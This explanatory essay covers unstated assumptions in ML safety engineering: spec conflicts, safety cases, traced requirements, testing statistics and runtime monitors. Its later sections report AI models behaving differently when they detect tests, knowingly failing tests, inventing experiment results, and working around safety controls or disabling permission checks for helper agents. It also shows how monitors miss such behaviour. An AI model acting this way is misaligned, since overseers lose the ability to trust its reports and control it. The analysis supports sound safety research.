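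In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness the foundation, within fixed limits and under human oversight. Instructions are normally the best guide to what a person values, but faithfulness now means more than following them. OpenAI dropped much of the detailed advice on style, on the grounds that more capable models need judgement for cases no instruction covers. It is also exploring ways to train models on the reasons behind the principles.

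This is sensible because no list of rules is complete, but it makes compliance harder to judge. Anyone can check whether a reply follows a formatting rule, but two careful readers may disagree about whether it shows care. This approach also leaves more to training, since the model has to learn from data how to apply each value. In the shipping experiment by Baines and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air had seen some clauses only in documents, and it followed those about half the time.

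*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested twelve leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 generated scenarios in which a model has to put one legitimate value ahead of another. The models diverged significantly in over 70,000 scenarios. Where disagreement was high, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common as elsewhere. In the specifications, the researchers found principles that contradict each other, wording that supports several readings, and guidance too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one. Models from different companies also consistently favoured different values, even where their training had similar aims.

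The higher violation rate in those scenarios may partly reflect contradictions in the document, not just worse behaviour by the models. If two principles conflict and neither has priority, any answer violates one of them, so even a perfectly obedient model would score badly. Counting violations therefore can't distinguish a disobedient model from a contradictory document. It also misses gaps in the document, because every answer complies where there is no guidance.

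Disagreement between models is a better way to find these places. The researchers propose that developers look for scenarios where models diverge and clarify the specification there. This takes little effort because nobody has to decide which model is right. But the method depends on the models having learned different habits. If similar training data have taught them all to fill a gap in the same way, they will agree, and the developer will have no reason to look there.

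## How can unwritten assumptions be found?

Proofs and tests check only stated conditions. Engineers can look for unstated ones by asking what each requirement is for, tracing it down to the model and its data, recording how the data was produced, and examining what the trained model responds to.

### The intent of each requirement

The easiest check is to list the cases people had in mind when they wrote a requirement and see whether the data contain them. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, some developers trained Covid detectors on chest scans and took their Covid-free examples from a widely used set of children's scans. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues report in *Machine Learning with Requirements* that the resulting models distinguished adults from children. A table of age group against diagnosis, made before training, would have shown almost no children with Covid and almost no adults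 without it.

Engineers should also ask what everybody considers too obvious to write down. Giunchiglia and colleagues describe a set of driving videos with 243 rules of this kind, for example that a traffic light can't move and can't be red and green at once. Six models trained without the rules broke at least one of them in 89% or more of their predictions, whatever threshold the researchers set for reporting a label. Some labels in the training data also broke the rules, for example where a vehicle was labelled both incoming and outgoing.

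Accuracy scores can hide such failures. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained separate models to predict a person's risk of developing diabetes within one year, two years and so on up to ten. The risk within five years can't be lower than the risk within four, but the neural networks' predictions broke this rule at least once for over 99% of people. The random forests, a simpler kind of model, broke it for the fewest people, about 20%, but scored lowest at predicting five-year risk.

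This method recovers what somebody knows but hasn't recorded, so a lot depends on whom the engineers ask. A radiologist would probably have asked about the patients' ages sooner than a programmer would. The method can't recover what nobody knows, such as the link a model learned between poisonous fish recipes and fishing trips.

### From hazards to data

AMLAS, a method developed at the University of York, makes this questioning systematic. Paterson and colleagues divide the work into six stages, covering the scope of the safety claim, model requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, engineers write part of a safety case, a structured argument in which every claim comes with its evidence, context and assumptions.

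The stop-sign detector example starts from the hazard of a car driving through a junction without stopping. The next step is to decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver. Turning this into a requirement on single video frames means knowing how many stop signs the car will meet, how fast it will be going, how well it brakes on a bad road and how many frames the camera takes. Someone who saw only the final figure, 95% of frames within 80 metres, couldn't tell that it depended on any of this.

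The engineers then list the conditions under which the model must maintain its performance. The example has four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. One data requirement is that the dataset include samples of every viable combination. There are up to 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 of these, so a dataset with many samples of rain and many of glare may still have none of a damaged sign in both rain and glare.

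When the engineers check the data, they find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. The images also come from Germany, so the engineers remove those with signs that don't exist on UK roads. Both repairs bring in new assumptions. With the first, the engineers assume that synthetic rain affects the detector as real rain does. With the second, they keep German stop signs and assume it doesn't matter that these mostly stand on the right of the road, whereas British ones mostly stand on the left.

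### What a traced number assumes

Most of the numbers in the stop-sign example are illustrative. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) derive theirs for a system that keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. They start with the conventional requirement that the detector shall output the positions of lane markings when they are visible. This doesn't define "visible" or specify how often the detector may be wrong. They argue that such a requirement must also state its assumptions, which then become requirements themselves.

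Their car is 1.8 metres wide and travels at a constant 31 metres per second in a lane 3.7 metres wide. The probability that it leaves its safe area must be less than $10^{-8}$ per hour. From this they derive that the estimate of the car's sideways position must not be off by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. Elsewhere they equate 94 frames with 0.94 seconds, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, in which the car travels 44 metres.

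To get from there to an error rate for the model, they have to assume how errors in successive frames are related. Suppose the probability of an error is $p$ in the first frame and grows by a factor $k$ with each further frame. The probability of 143 errors in a row, which must stay below $6 \times 10^{-10}$, is then

$$\prod_{i=0}^{142} p\,k^{i} = p^{143}\,k^{10{,}153}$$

Shahbeigi and colleagues set $k = 1.05$ and report a limit of 0.027 for $p$, which this formula reproduces. Other assumptions give very different limits for the same safety target:

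| Assumption about successive frames | Highest error rate allowed per frame |
|---|---|
| errors are independent ($k = 1$) | 0.86 |
| each frame multiplies the probability by 1.05 | 0.027 |
| an error, once made, lasts for all 143 frames | 0.0000000006 |

The middle row can't be literally true, because $p\,k^i$ exceeds 1 from the 76th frame onwards. The last row is plausible, since a stretch of worn paint can easily be 44 metres long. Shahbeigi and colleagues accept that a gap in the data can make a system fail every time a particular input occurs, and that developers have to eliminate such failures because no probability target can deal with them.

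Two later steps also look doubtful. The final requirement is an accuracy of at least 0.889, which allows an error rate of 0.111, four times the limit just derived. Shahbeigi and colleagues justify this by citing other protections in the car and validation results, but they show no calculation. They also require the mean squared error of detected lane positions to be below "0.66 m". Mean squared error is measured in square metres here, and a value of 0.66 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the system can tolerate. Readers can find these problems only because the case study traces each number to the one above it.

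The case study starts with a small part of the operating domain, such as sunny weather, and adds conditions one at a time until it covers the whole domain. Engineers can leave out conditions that don't affect the model, which might include air temperature, but they have to record each omission. A reviewer can then object, for example, that air temperature matters because frost forms on lenses. The chain of requirements stops at the model, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the requirements on the dataset to future work.

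### Records of how the data came about

Some assumptions are about events that leave no trace in the finished dataset, such as what somebody told the labellers. AMLAS therefore includes a log of how and why the developers collected, processed and augmented the data. Giunchiglia and colleagues also point to the "datasheets" proposed by Gebru and colleagues, which are standard sets of questions about why a dataset exists, what it contains, who collected and labelled it, and which uses are unsuitable.

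In the stop-sign example, one data requirement says that the box drawn around a stop sign must enclose the whole sign, even if something hides part of it. As evidence, Paterson and colleagues say that staff learned to label partially hidden *vehicles*. This is probably a slip in the paper, but in a real project it could mean that nobody had taught the labellers the rule for signs. A reviewer could discover that only from a record of the training.

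A record leaves out what its authors didn't notice or didn't think worth noting. It also doesn't show what effect the data will have. For text written by a language model, the record should also name the model and its prompt, because of subliminal learning.

### The domain the model actually has

All of these methods describe the operating domain in human terms. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, Ryan and McDermid argue that a trained network's operating domain is different because it depends on patterns in arrays of numbers, and that relying on the human description leads to false confidence. In their example, an object detector labelled a picture painted on a building as a bus. People list fog and rain because they find those conditions hard, but the network may have trouble with different ones.

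They also cite the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a test vehicle killed a pedestrian pushing a bicycle. The system kept reclassifying the pedestrian and lost track of where the pedestrian was heading. A list of road users that included both pedestrians and cyclists would have seemed to cover this case.

Ryan and McDermid want engineers to examine the trained model, compare its real domain with the intended one, and decide for each gap whether to retrain or to protect against it elsewhere in the system. They would retrain only for serious gaps, partly because retraining may shift the other gaps. They don't say how to examine the model and are unsure how feasible it is, since someone has to translate the network's representations into terms a safety engineer can use.

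Some methods can partly reveal unwritten assumptions. In the AMLAS example, engineers add more and more artificial fog to the test images until the detector falls below its required score, which locates the edge of its real domain in one direction. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, measure coverage of combinations. A team can require that every pair of levels from two different conditions appears in at least one image, rather than requiring all 1,728 combinations of the stop-sign conditions. There are 183 such pairs, and each image covers 15 of them. The tool can suggest images that would fill the most gaps, though people have to discard some suggestions, such as sunshine with snow and a rainbow.

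Sahu and Carlan also look for patterns of activity inside the network that the test data never produce. This can expose a gap that nobody's list of conditions covers, and the tool can suggest what kinds of new samples would help fill it. For language models, the closest equivalent so far is the automated search by Murray and colleagues, which started from the model's replies and found that the model disputed correct sums when a question had a certain form, a condition that no list of operating conditions would have included.

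### The drone's landing detector

For the fictional drone that has to recognise when it has landed, these steps mostly raise questions about where the data came from. The developers recorded a light aircraft's landings and used a generative model to produce more, so they need reasons to think that the aircraft lands like the drone and that the artificial landings resemble real ones.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would show it false |
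|---|---|---|
| The drone's touchdowns produce readings like the aircraft's | a few recorded landings of the drone itself | the drone, being lighter or slower, lands with jolts outside the recorded range |
| The drone's sensors behave like the aircraft's | the same models, mountings and sampling rates | the altimeter sits at a different height, or its software smooths the readings |
| Artificial landings keep the real relations between the four readings | comparison with recorded landings that the generator never saw | the detector does well on artificial landings and worse on these |
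| The recordings cover the surfaces and weather the drone will meet | a log of surface, wind and wetness for each flight | an empty cell, such as gentle landings on wet ground |
| Labellers agree on when "landing" becomes "landed" | a written rule, and two people labelling the same flights | they differ by longer than the flight controls can tolerate |

The third assumption has failed in a related case. *Image Segmentation to Identify Safe Landing Zones for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021) tested a camera-based system on landing videos from a computer game. As the drone came down towards the sea, the game began to draw ripples and small waves, and the system suddenly marked more unsafe areas as safe. The sudden change came partly from how the game adds detail at close range, so the result may be weak evidence about real water.

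A flight log would show that nobody had landed in wet conditions, but not that a gentle wet landing gives almost the same readings as steady flight. To find that out, someone has to search the data for near-identical readings with different labels, or understand how the altimeter works.

### What the law and the standards ask

Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to formulate assumptions about their training, validation and test data, in particular about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Providers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act, and take account of the geographical, behavioural and other features of the setting where people will use the system.

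This duty does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, mainly because the supporting standards were late. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Cars and civil aircraft are on a separate list, to which Article 10 does not apply directly, so the lane-centring system and the drone would fall under it only through the rules of their own sectors.

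Under the Act, a provider who follows the official European standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published. In the meantime, AESIA, the Spanish supervisory agency, refers providers to the international ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality in its non-binding *Data and data governance guideline*.

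In the car industry, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. Sahu and Carlan note that under this standard, datasets should approximate the real world well, but that it gives no practical guidance on how to collect them. In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles. Paterson and colleagues list it among the guidance that AMLAS has supported.

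Aviation is further behind. SAE International and EUROCAE planned to publish their joint machine learning standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025*, published that month, still lists it as under development. EASA has proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI, which would apply the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal would apply the specifications to each branch of the industry.

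Article 10 is useful mainly because a provider who has written down no assumptions has plainly failed to comply with it. But it doesn't require providers to say what would show an assumption to be false, so a provider could satisfy its wording with a page of safe generalities.

### Can a list of assumptions be complete?

A team that does all of this still can't know that it has found every unwritten assumption. Each step compares the data or the model with a list of hazards, weather conditions or obvious rules, which people also wrote and which may be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to assure the completeness of an operating domain. In their safety case, they explicitly assume that the analysis of the whole system has identified the right safety requirements.

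Two teams could search for assumptions separately and use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many they have both missed, as software engineers sometimes do with defects. If one team finds 20 assumptions, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's. If it has also found half of all assumptions, there are about 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so they have missed about 5. But this works only if every assumption is about equally easy to find. Assumptions that neither team would ever think of don't affect the overlap, so the estimate leaves them out, and they are the ones that matter here.

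The usual reply is that a safety case doesn't need to be complete if engineers keep revising it. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a system that helps to diagnose prostate cancer. Engineers had applied AMLAS to it, but clinical use revealed a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. The system could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue on its map. A test that counted correct diagnoses would have scored this as a success. The discovery led the team to re-examine its original hazard analysis.

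This reply works well for systems whose early failures are visible and do limited harm. A doctor could look at the prostate system's map. But Anthropic's security exercises relied on a false belief about internet access, and the company found the first break-ins only when it searched old transcripts after a competitor's disclosure. Revision then came too late to protect the organisations whose systems the models had entered.

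Recording a doubt also helps before anything goes wrong, because the operator can turn it into a limit on use. If the flight log has no wet landings, the operator can keep the drone on dry strips until someone has recorded some. Nobody can set such a limit for a condition nobody has thought of, so however long the list of assumptions is, the first deployment needs to be one where the harm from a surprise would be tolerable.

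## How far can testing and monitoring check an assumption?

A clean test record puts a limit on how often a model fails. Suppose the model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and engineers draw $n$ inputs independently and test it on each. It passes every test with probability

$$(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is large enough to make this less than 5%, a clean record would be a surprising piece of luck. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

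$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Confirming very low rates takes an impractical number of tests. The lane-keeping system in the case study by Shahbeigi and colleagues is allowed to leave its safe area less than $10^{-8}$ times per hour. Showing this by testing alone would take 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or about 34,000 years.

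The rule requires independent tests. A million video frames from a few long drives count as far fewer than a million tests, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. The rule also assumes that whoever scores the tests notices every failure, and that nobody retrains the model afterwards.

The assumption that matters most here is about where the inputs come from. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define the failure rate relative to an operational profile $O(x)$, the probability that input $x$ occurs in use:

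$$\text{failure rate} = \sum_{x \,:\, h_w(x)\text{ is wrong}} O(x)$$

The test record limits this sum only for the profile that produced the test inputs. More elaborate statistical bounds, which add a penalty for the model's complexity to its measured error, are limited in the same way. In *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, Kaindl and Kramer (2020) propose using such bounds in safety calculations, but note that the bounds normally assume the same distribution in training and testing, and that the data must match the intended operating domain.

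### A cue that is rare in testing

Take a model that fails on 8.7% of inputs containing a certain cue and never fails otherwise. The figure comes from the fishing-trip question put to the model trained on poisonous fish recipes. Suppose that one test input in 100,000 contains the cue. The chance of failure per test is then 0.087 × 0.00001, or 0.00000087, and a million tests produce 0.87 failures on average. The probability of none at all is

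$$(1 - 0.00000087)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx e^{-0.87} \approx 0.42$$

In about two cases out of five, the engineers see no failures and conclude that the failure rate is below 3 in a million, which is true of the population they sampled. But if another company uses the same weights in an app for anglers, where every input contains the cue, the app fails 8.7% of the time, 100,000 times the actual rate in that population.

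The engineers would need to test about 3.4 million random inputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one failure, but only 33 if they tested only inputs with the cue.

Subgroup tests do this by scoring one kind of input separately. The $3/n$ rule then uses the subgroup's own $n$. Only about ten of the million random tests include the cue. For a sample this small, the exact limit, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, is more accurate than $3/n$, and ten passes show only that the failure rate on inputs with the cue is below 26%.

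Tests under shifted conditions change something across the whole test set. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, changed the time of day in hospital records. Engineers can run such a test without knowing how the model uses the time of day, but they have to suspect that it might.

Matched pairs are inputs that differ in only one feature. Dubiński and colleagues could trace the misaligned answers to the fishing trip because an otherwise identical message about a road trip produced none. Pairs are also useful when nobody can define the right answer, because testers only need to know that the change should make no difference.

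All of these work only if someone has thought of the cue. Dubiński and colleagues knew to ask about fishing because they had written the recipes. A broader standard test wouldn't have revealed the behaviour, because the same model did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a truthfulness test, when the questions had nothing to do with the sea.

Automated searches for failures can turn up cues that nobody suspected, but a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Rueß and Burton point out in *Safe AI* (2022) that such searches usually give no explicit level of confidence that no failure exists. The $3/n$ rule doesn't apply because the search program picks its inputs deliberately rather than at random.

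### When the test itself is the cue

A test may also contain signs that it is a test, which ordinary use lacks. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 language models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

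In a separate comparison of six models, Li and colleagues found that the models also made the opposite mistake, classifying real coding sessions as tests about half the time. The style of the model that wrote each transcript affected the answers too, so small differences between models' scores don't mean much. The benchmark also only measures whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show how often they consider the possibility unprompted.

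There is evidence that models recognise when they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 20% of cases early in training and 80% by the end. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports a rate of 20.6% in experimental models, some of which searched for files with names like "grader.py". By contrast, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, from May 2026, found extremely low rates in its tests. The rates vary with the test, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

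A model's recognition that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Value Leakage* (2026) tested this by comparing prompts with and without a sentence saying they were part of an evaluation. The added sentence greatly reduced the fault being measured, which was the influence of the models' own values on their answers. *The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* similarly told models that safety researchers would review their answers. Claude Opus 4.7 became about 34 percentage points less likely to refuse harmful requests, while a large Qwen model became 22 points more likely to refuse them. Neither model mentioned the evaluation in its reasoning on the prompts used for this comparison.

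The same study compared prompts that another research group had labelled as tests or as ordinary use. Across six models, refusal rates were 7.5 to 13.0 points higher on the test prompts. This is weaker evidence because the two sets contain different requests, and the test prompts may have been more obviously harmful.

Experiments that alter models' reasoning give mixed results. According to Hobbhahn, removing thoughts about being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and inserting them decreased it. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a later experiment on models with public weights, in which such edits had at most small effects on the answers. Both results can be true if the effect differs between models, or if a model reacts to signs of a test in the prompt regardless of what its written reasoning contains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)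 for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models, but this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly.

Even a small difference in behaviour between tests and real use can matter a lot for rare failures. Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 1% of the cases it takes to be real. Its failure rate in testing is 0.05 × 1% = 0.05%. If it always recognises real use as real, its failure rate there is 1%, twenty times as high. A model that recognises every test could have a perfect record in testing and any failure rate in real use. Running more tests doesn't help then, because the model can tell every test input from real use.

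Test results can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is, so developers cannot correct them by assuming that models always behave better in tests. Opus 4.7 refused less when told about a review, and Anthropic has found cases of models knowingly failing a test because they believed the situation was fake.

According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, quoted in a post by Ivanov, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found no severe misalignment, but the model talked a great deal about being tested. Apollo decided that it couldn't learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. When Anthropic suppressed one of the model's internal representations of being tested, misaligned behaviour increased moderately. In May 2026, Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* argued that outside testers need access to models'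 internals for this reason.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A runtime monitor is a separate check on a model's inputs, internal activity or outputs while the model is in use. It has an advantage over a test because it works on the inputs that actually arrive. Kaindl and Kramer borrow the idea of an "applicability domain" from chemical risk assessment, where a model may interpolate between known cases but not extrapolate beyond them. Outside that domain, the system should decline to answer.

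The simplest monitor records the range of each measurement in the training data and raises an alarm when a new input falls outside it. This would stop the cat-and-dog classifier from labelling a 400 kg horse. Other monitors compare the network's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the training data. Others train several networks from different starting weights and raise an alarm when they disagree, as the two thermometer models did when one thermometer failed. But as with retraining under several seeds, agreement doesn't show that the training data determined the answer.

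Some changes are impossible to detect from single inputs. Suppose no input is more than $k$ times as likely in the new environment as in the old one. Adding up the probabilities of all the inputs that trigger an alarm gives

$$P_{\text{new}}(\text{alarm}) \le k \, P_{\text{old}}(\text{alarm})$$

If rain goes from 30% of driving to 60% and nothing else changes, $k$ is 2. An alarm that goes off falsely on 1% of the old inputs can then go off on at most 2% of the new ones, however good it is. Yet the same change pushed the detector in the earlier example over its permitted failure rate. A monitor could detect this change only by counting rainy inputs over time, and someone would have to set it up to do that.

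The very smooth wet landing is harder still, because a monitor that receives only the landing detector's readings can't distinguish it from steady flight either. The monitor would need its own sensor.

A model can also fail on familiar inputs or succeed on unfamiliar ones. Language models are trained on a lot of text about fishing trips, so a detector of unfamiliar text would be unlikely to stop the fishing question.

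### Conditions derived from the network

*Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment* (Ahmed, Gao and Rajan, 2024) presents DeepInfer, a tool meant to infer a model's unwritten assumptions about its inputs from its weights. It uses an idea from program verification called the weakest precondition, which is the least demanding condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. DeepInfer starts with a condition on the network's output, such as a value of at least 0.95, and works backwards through the layers to a condition on each input feature. Most layers have no exact inverse, so it uses a least-squares approximation, and the resulting input conditions do not strictly guarantee the output condition.

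DeepInfer then counts how often validation data violate each condition and uses the average as a threshold. When the model is in use, DeepInfer compares the violations for each feature with this threshold and marks the prediction as untrustworthy if more features are above it than below.

Ahmed and colleagues tested it on 29 small networks that use tables of data on diabetes, house prices, bank customers and credit. For the more accurate networks, they report a recall of 0.98 and precision and accuracy of 0.76. An older tool, SelfChecker, had a recall of 0.59.

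These figures are less impressive than they look, because "recall" here is the share of correct predictions that DeepInfer accepts. A safety engineer would care more about the wrong predictions it rejects. One diabetes network made 119 correct predictions and 34 wrong ones:

| | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Accuracy of the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepInfer | 118 of 119 | 1 of 34 | 77.8% |
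| accepting everything | 119 of 119 | 0 of 34 | 77.8% |

For the diabetes network, DeepInfer was no more accurate than having no monitor. On one of the credit networks, it caught one of two mistakes but also rejected 126 correct predictions. The paper's diabetes result implies two rejections, but elsewhere the paper lists 43 rejections and two uncertain cases for that network.

The method also has a problem that better engineering wouldn't solve. Applied to the cat-and-dog classifier, the requirement of at least 0.95 for "dog" gives

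$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(m-10)/2}} \ge 0.95 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m \ge 10 + 2\ln 19 \approx 15.9 \text{ kg}$$

This is an exact weakest precondition, and the horse satisfies it easily, because the condition describes only which inputs make the network confident.

### Reading a language model's internal activity

A monitor for a language model can use the activations the model computes. The simplest kind is a probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations and raises an alarm when the sum is too high. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones and reached an AUROC above 0.7 in all six models it examined. The activations therefore contain some information about whether a prompt is a test, but these probes are far from reliable enough to serve as an alarm.

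Even a much better monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose it catches 90% of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million actions it catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The monitor may still be useful if another model or a person can check its alarms with little effort.

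Anthropic has gone further with tools that translate a model's activations into text. Its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a review in which a Claude model used such a tool on transcripts that other monitoring had flagged. In one transcript, the model under review rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the second version "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no means of running code. The translated activations described the passage as an invented account of an experiment. In another, the model gave an emotionally dependent user good support over many simulated months, while the translations repeatedly described the conversation as a graded exercise, though nobody had mentioned one.

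These examples show that activations can reveal things that readers can't learn from a model's words alone. They don't show how often the tool misses something or gives a false result. The reviewer worked mainly on transcripts that already looked suspicious, the activations came from an early version of the model, and Anthropic reports no error rates for the method.

Monitors of written reasoning and actions face a different difficulty, because a model may be able to hide what they look for. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found the model working around safety controls, or starting helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That figure includes only what the monitor caught, and Anthropic rates the model among the most capable it has tested at controlling what its reasoning shows and at finishing covert side tasks undetected.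 Outsiders get only summaries of reasoning from many commercial models, and summaries also lose information. In *Value Leakage*, a judge found talk of being tested in 5.1% of full reasoning records but only 2.6% of summaries.

### Which assumptions a monitor can observe

A monitor can check an assumption only when it measures something that would be different if the assumption were false. Assumptions that look similar in writing can therefore differ in whether a monitor can check them.

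| Assumption | Can a monitor check it in use? |
|---|---|
| Altimeter readings stay within the range in the training data | Yes, by comparing each reading with the recorded limits |
| A security exercise has no route to the internet | Largely, by trying to reach outside addresses before and during each run |
| It rains during at most 30% of driving | Yes, but only by counting over many drives |
| The altimeter is reading correctly | Only with another sensor to compare it with |
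| The owner of a computer has agreed to the exercise | Only by checking a list of permitted systems, which may itself be wrong |
| Labellers agreed on what "landed" means | No, because the labelling was finished before the drone flew |
| The model would act the same way if it saw no sign of a test | No, because the monitor observes only what the model does with the input it has |

For the last two, engineers need other evidence. They can ask two people to label the same flights, or compare the model's behaviour on matched prompts. Later results can also help. For example, a biopsy may show that a melanoma detector was wrong even though nothing in the photograph revealed the error.

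Later results don't help when people disagree about what the system was for. Rueß and Burton call the difference between the function people intended and the one they specified a "semantic gap". A monitor built from the specification has the same gap. If labellers counted a drone as landed as soon as one wheel touched the ground, but the flight controls need all the wheels down, a monitor that checks the landing detector against those labels will not flag it for reporting a landing with only one wheel down.

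An alarm is also useful only if there is something safe to do next. A program can stop a security exercise as soon as a connection to the internet succeeds, but a drone a metre above a wet runway still has to land. Its designers need to give it a fallback that doesn't depend on the detector that may no longer be reliable.
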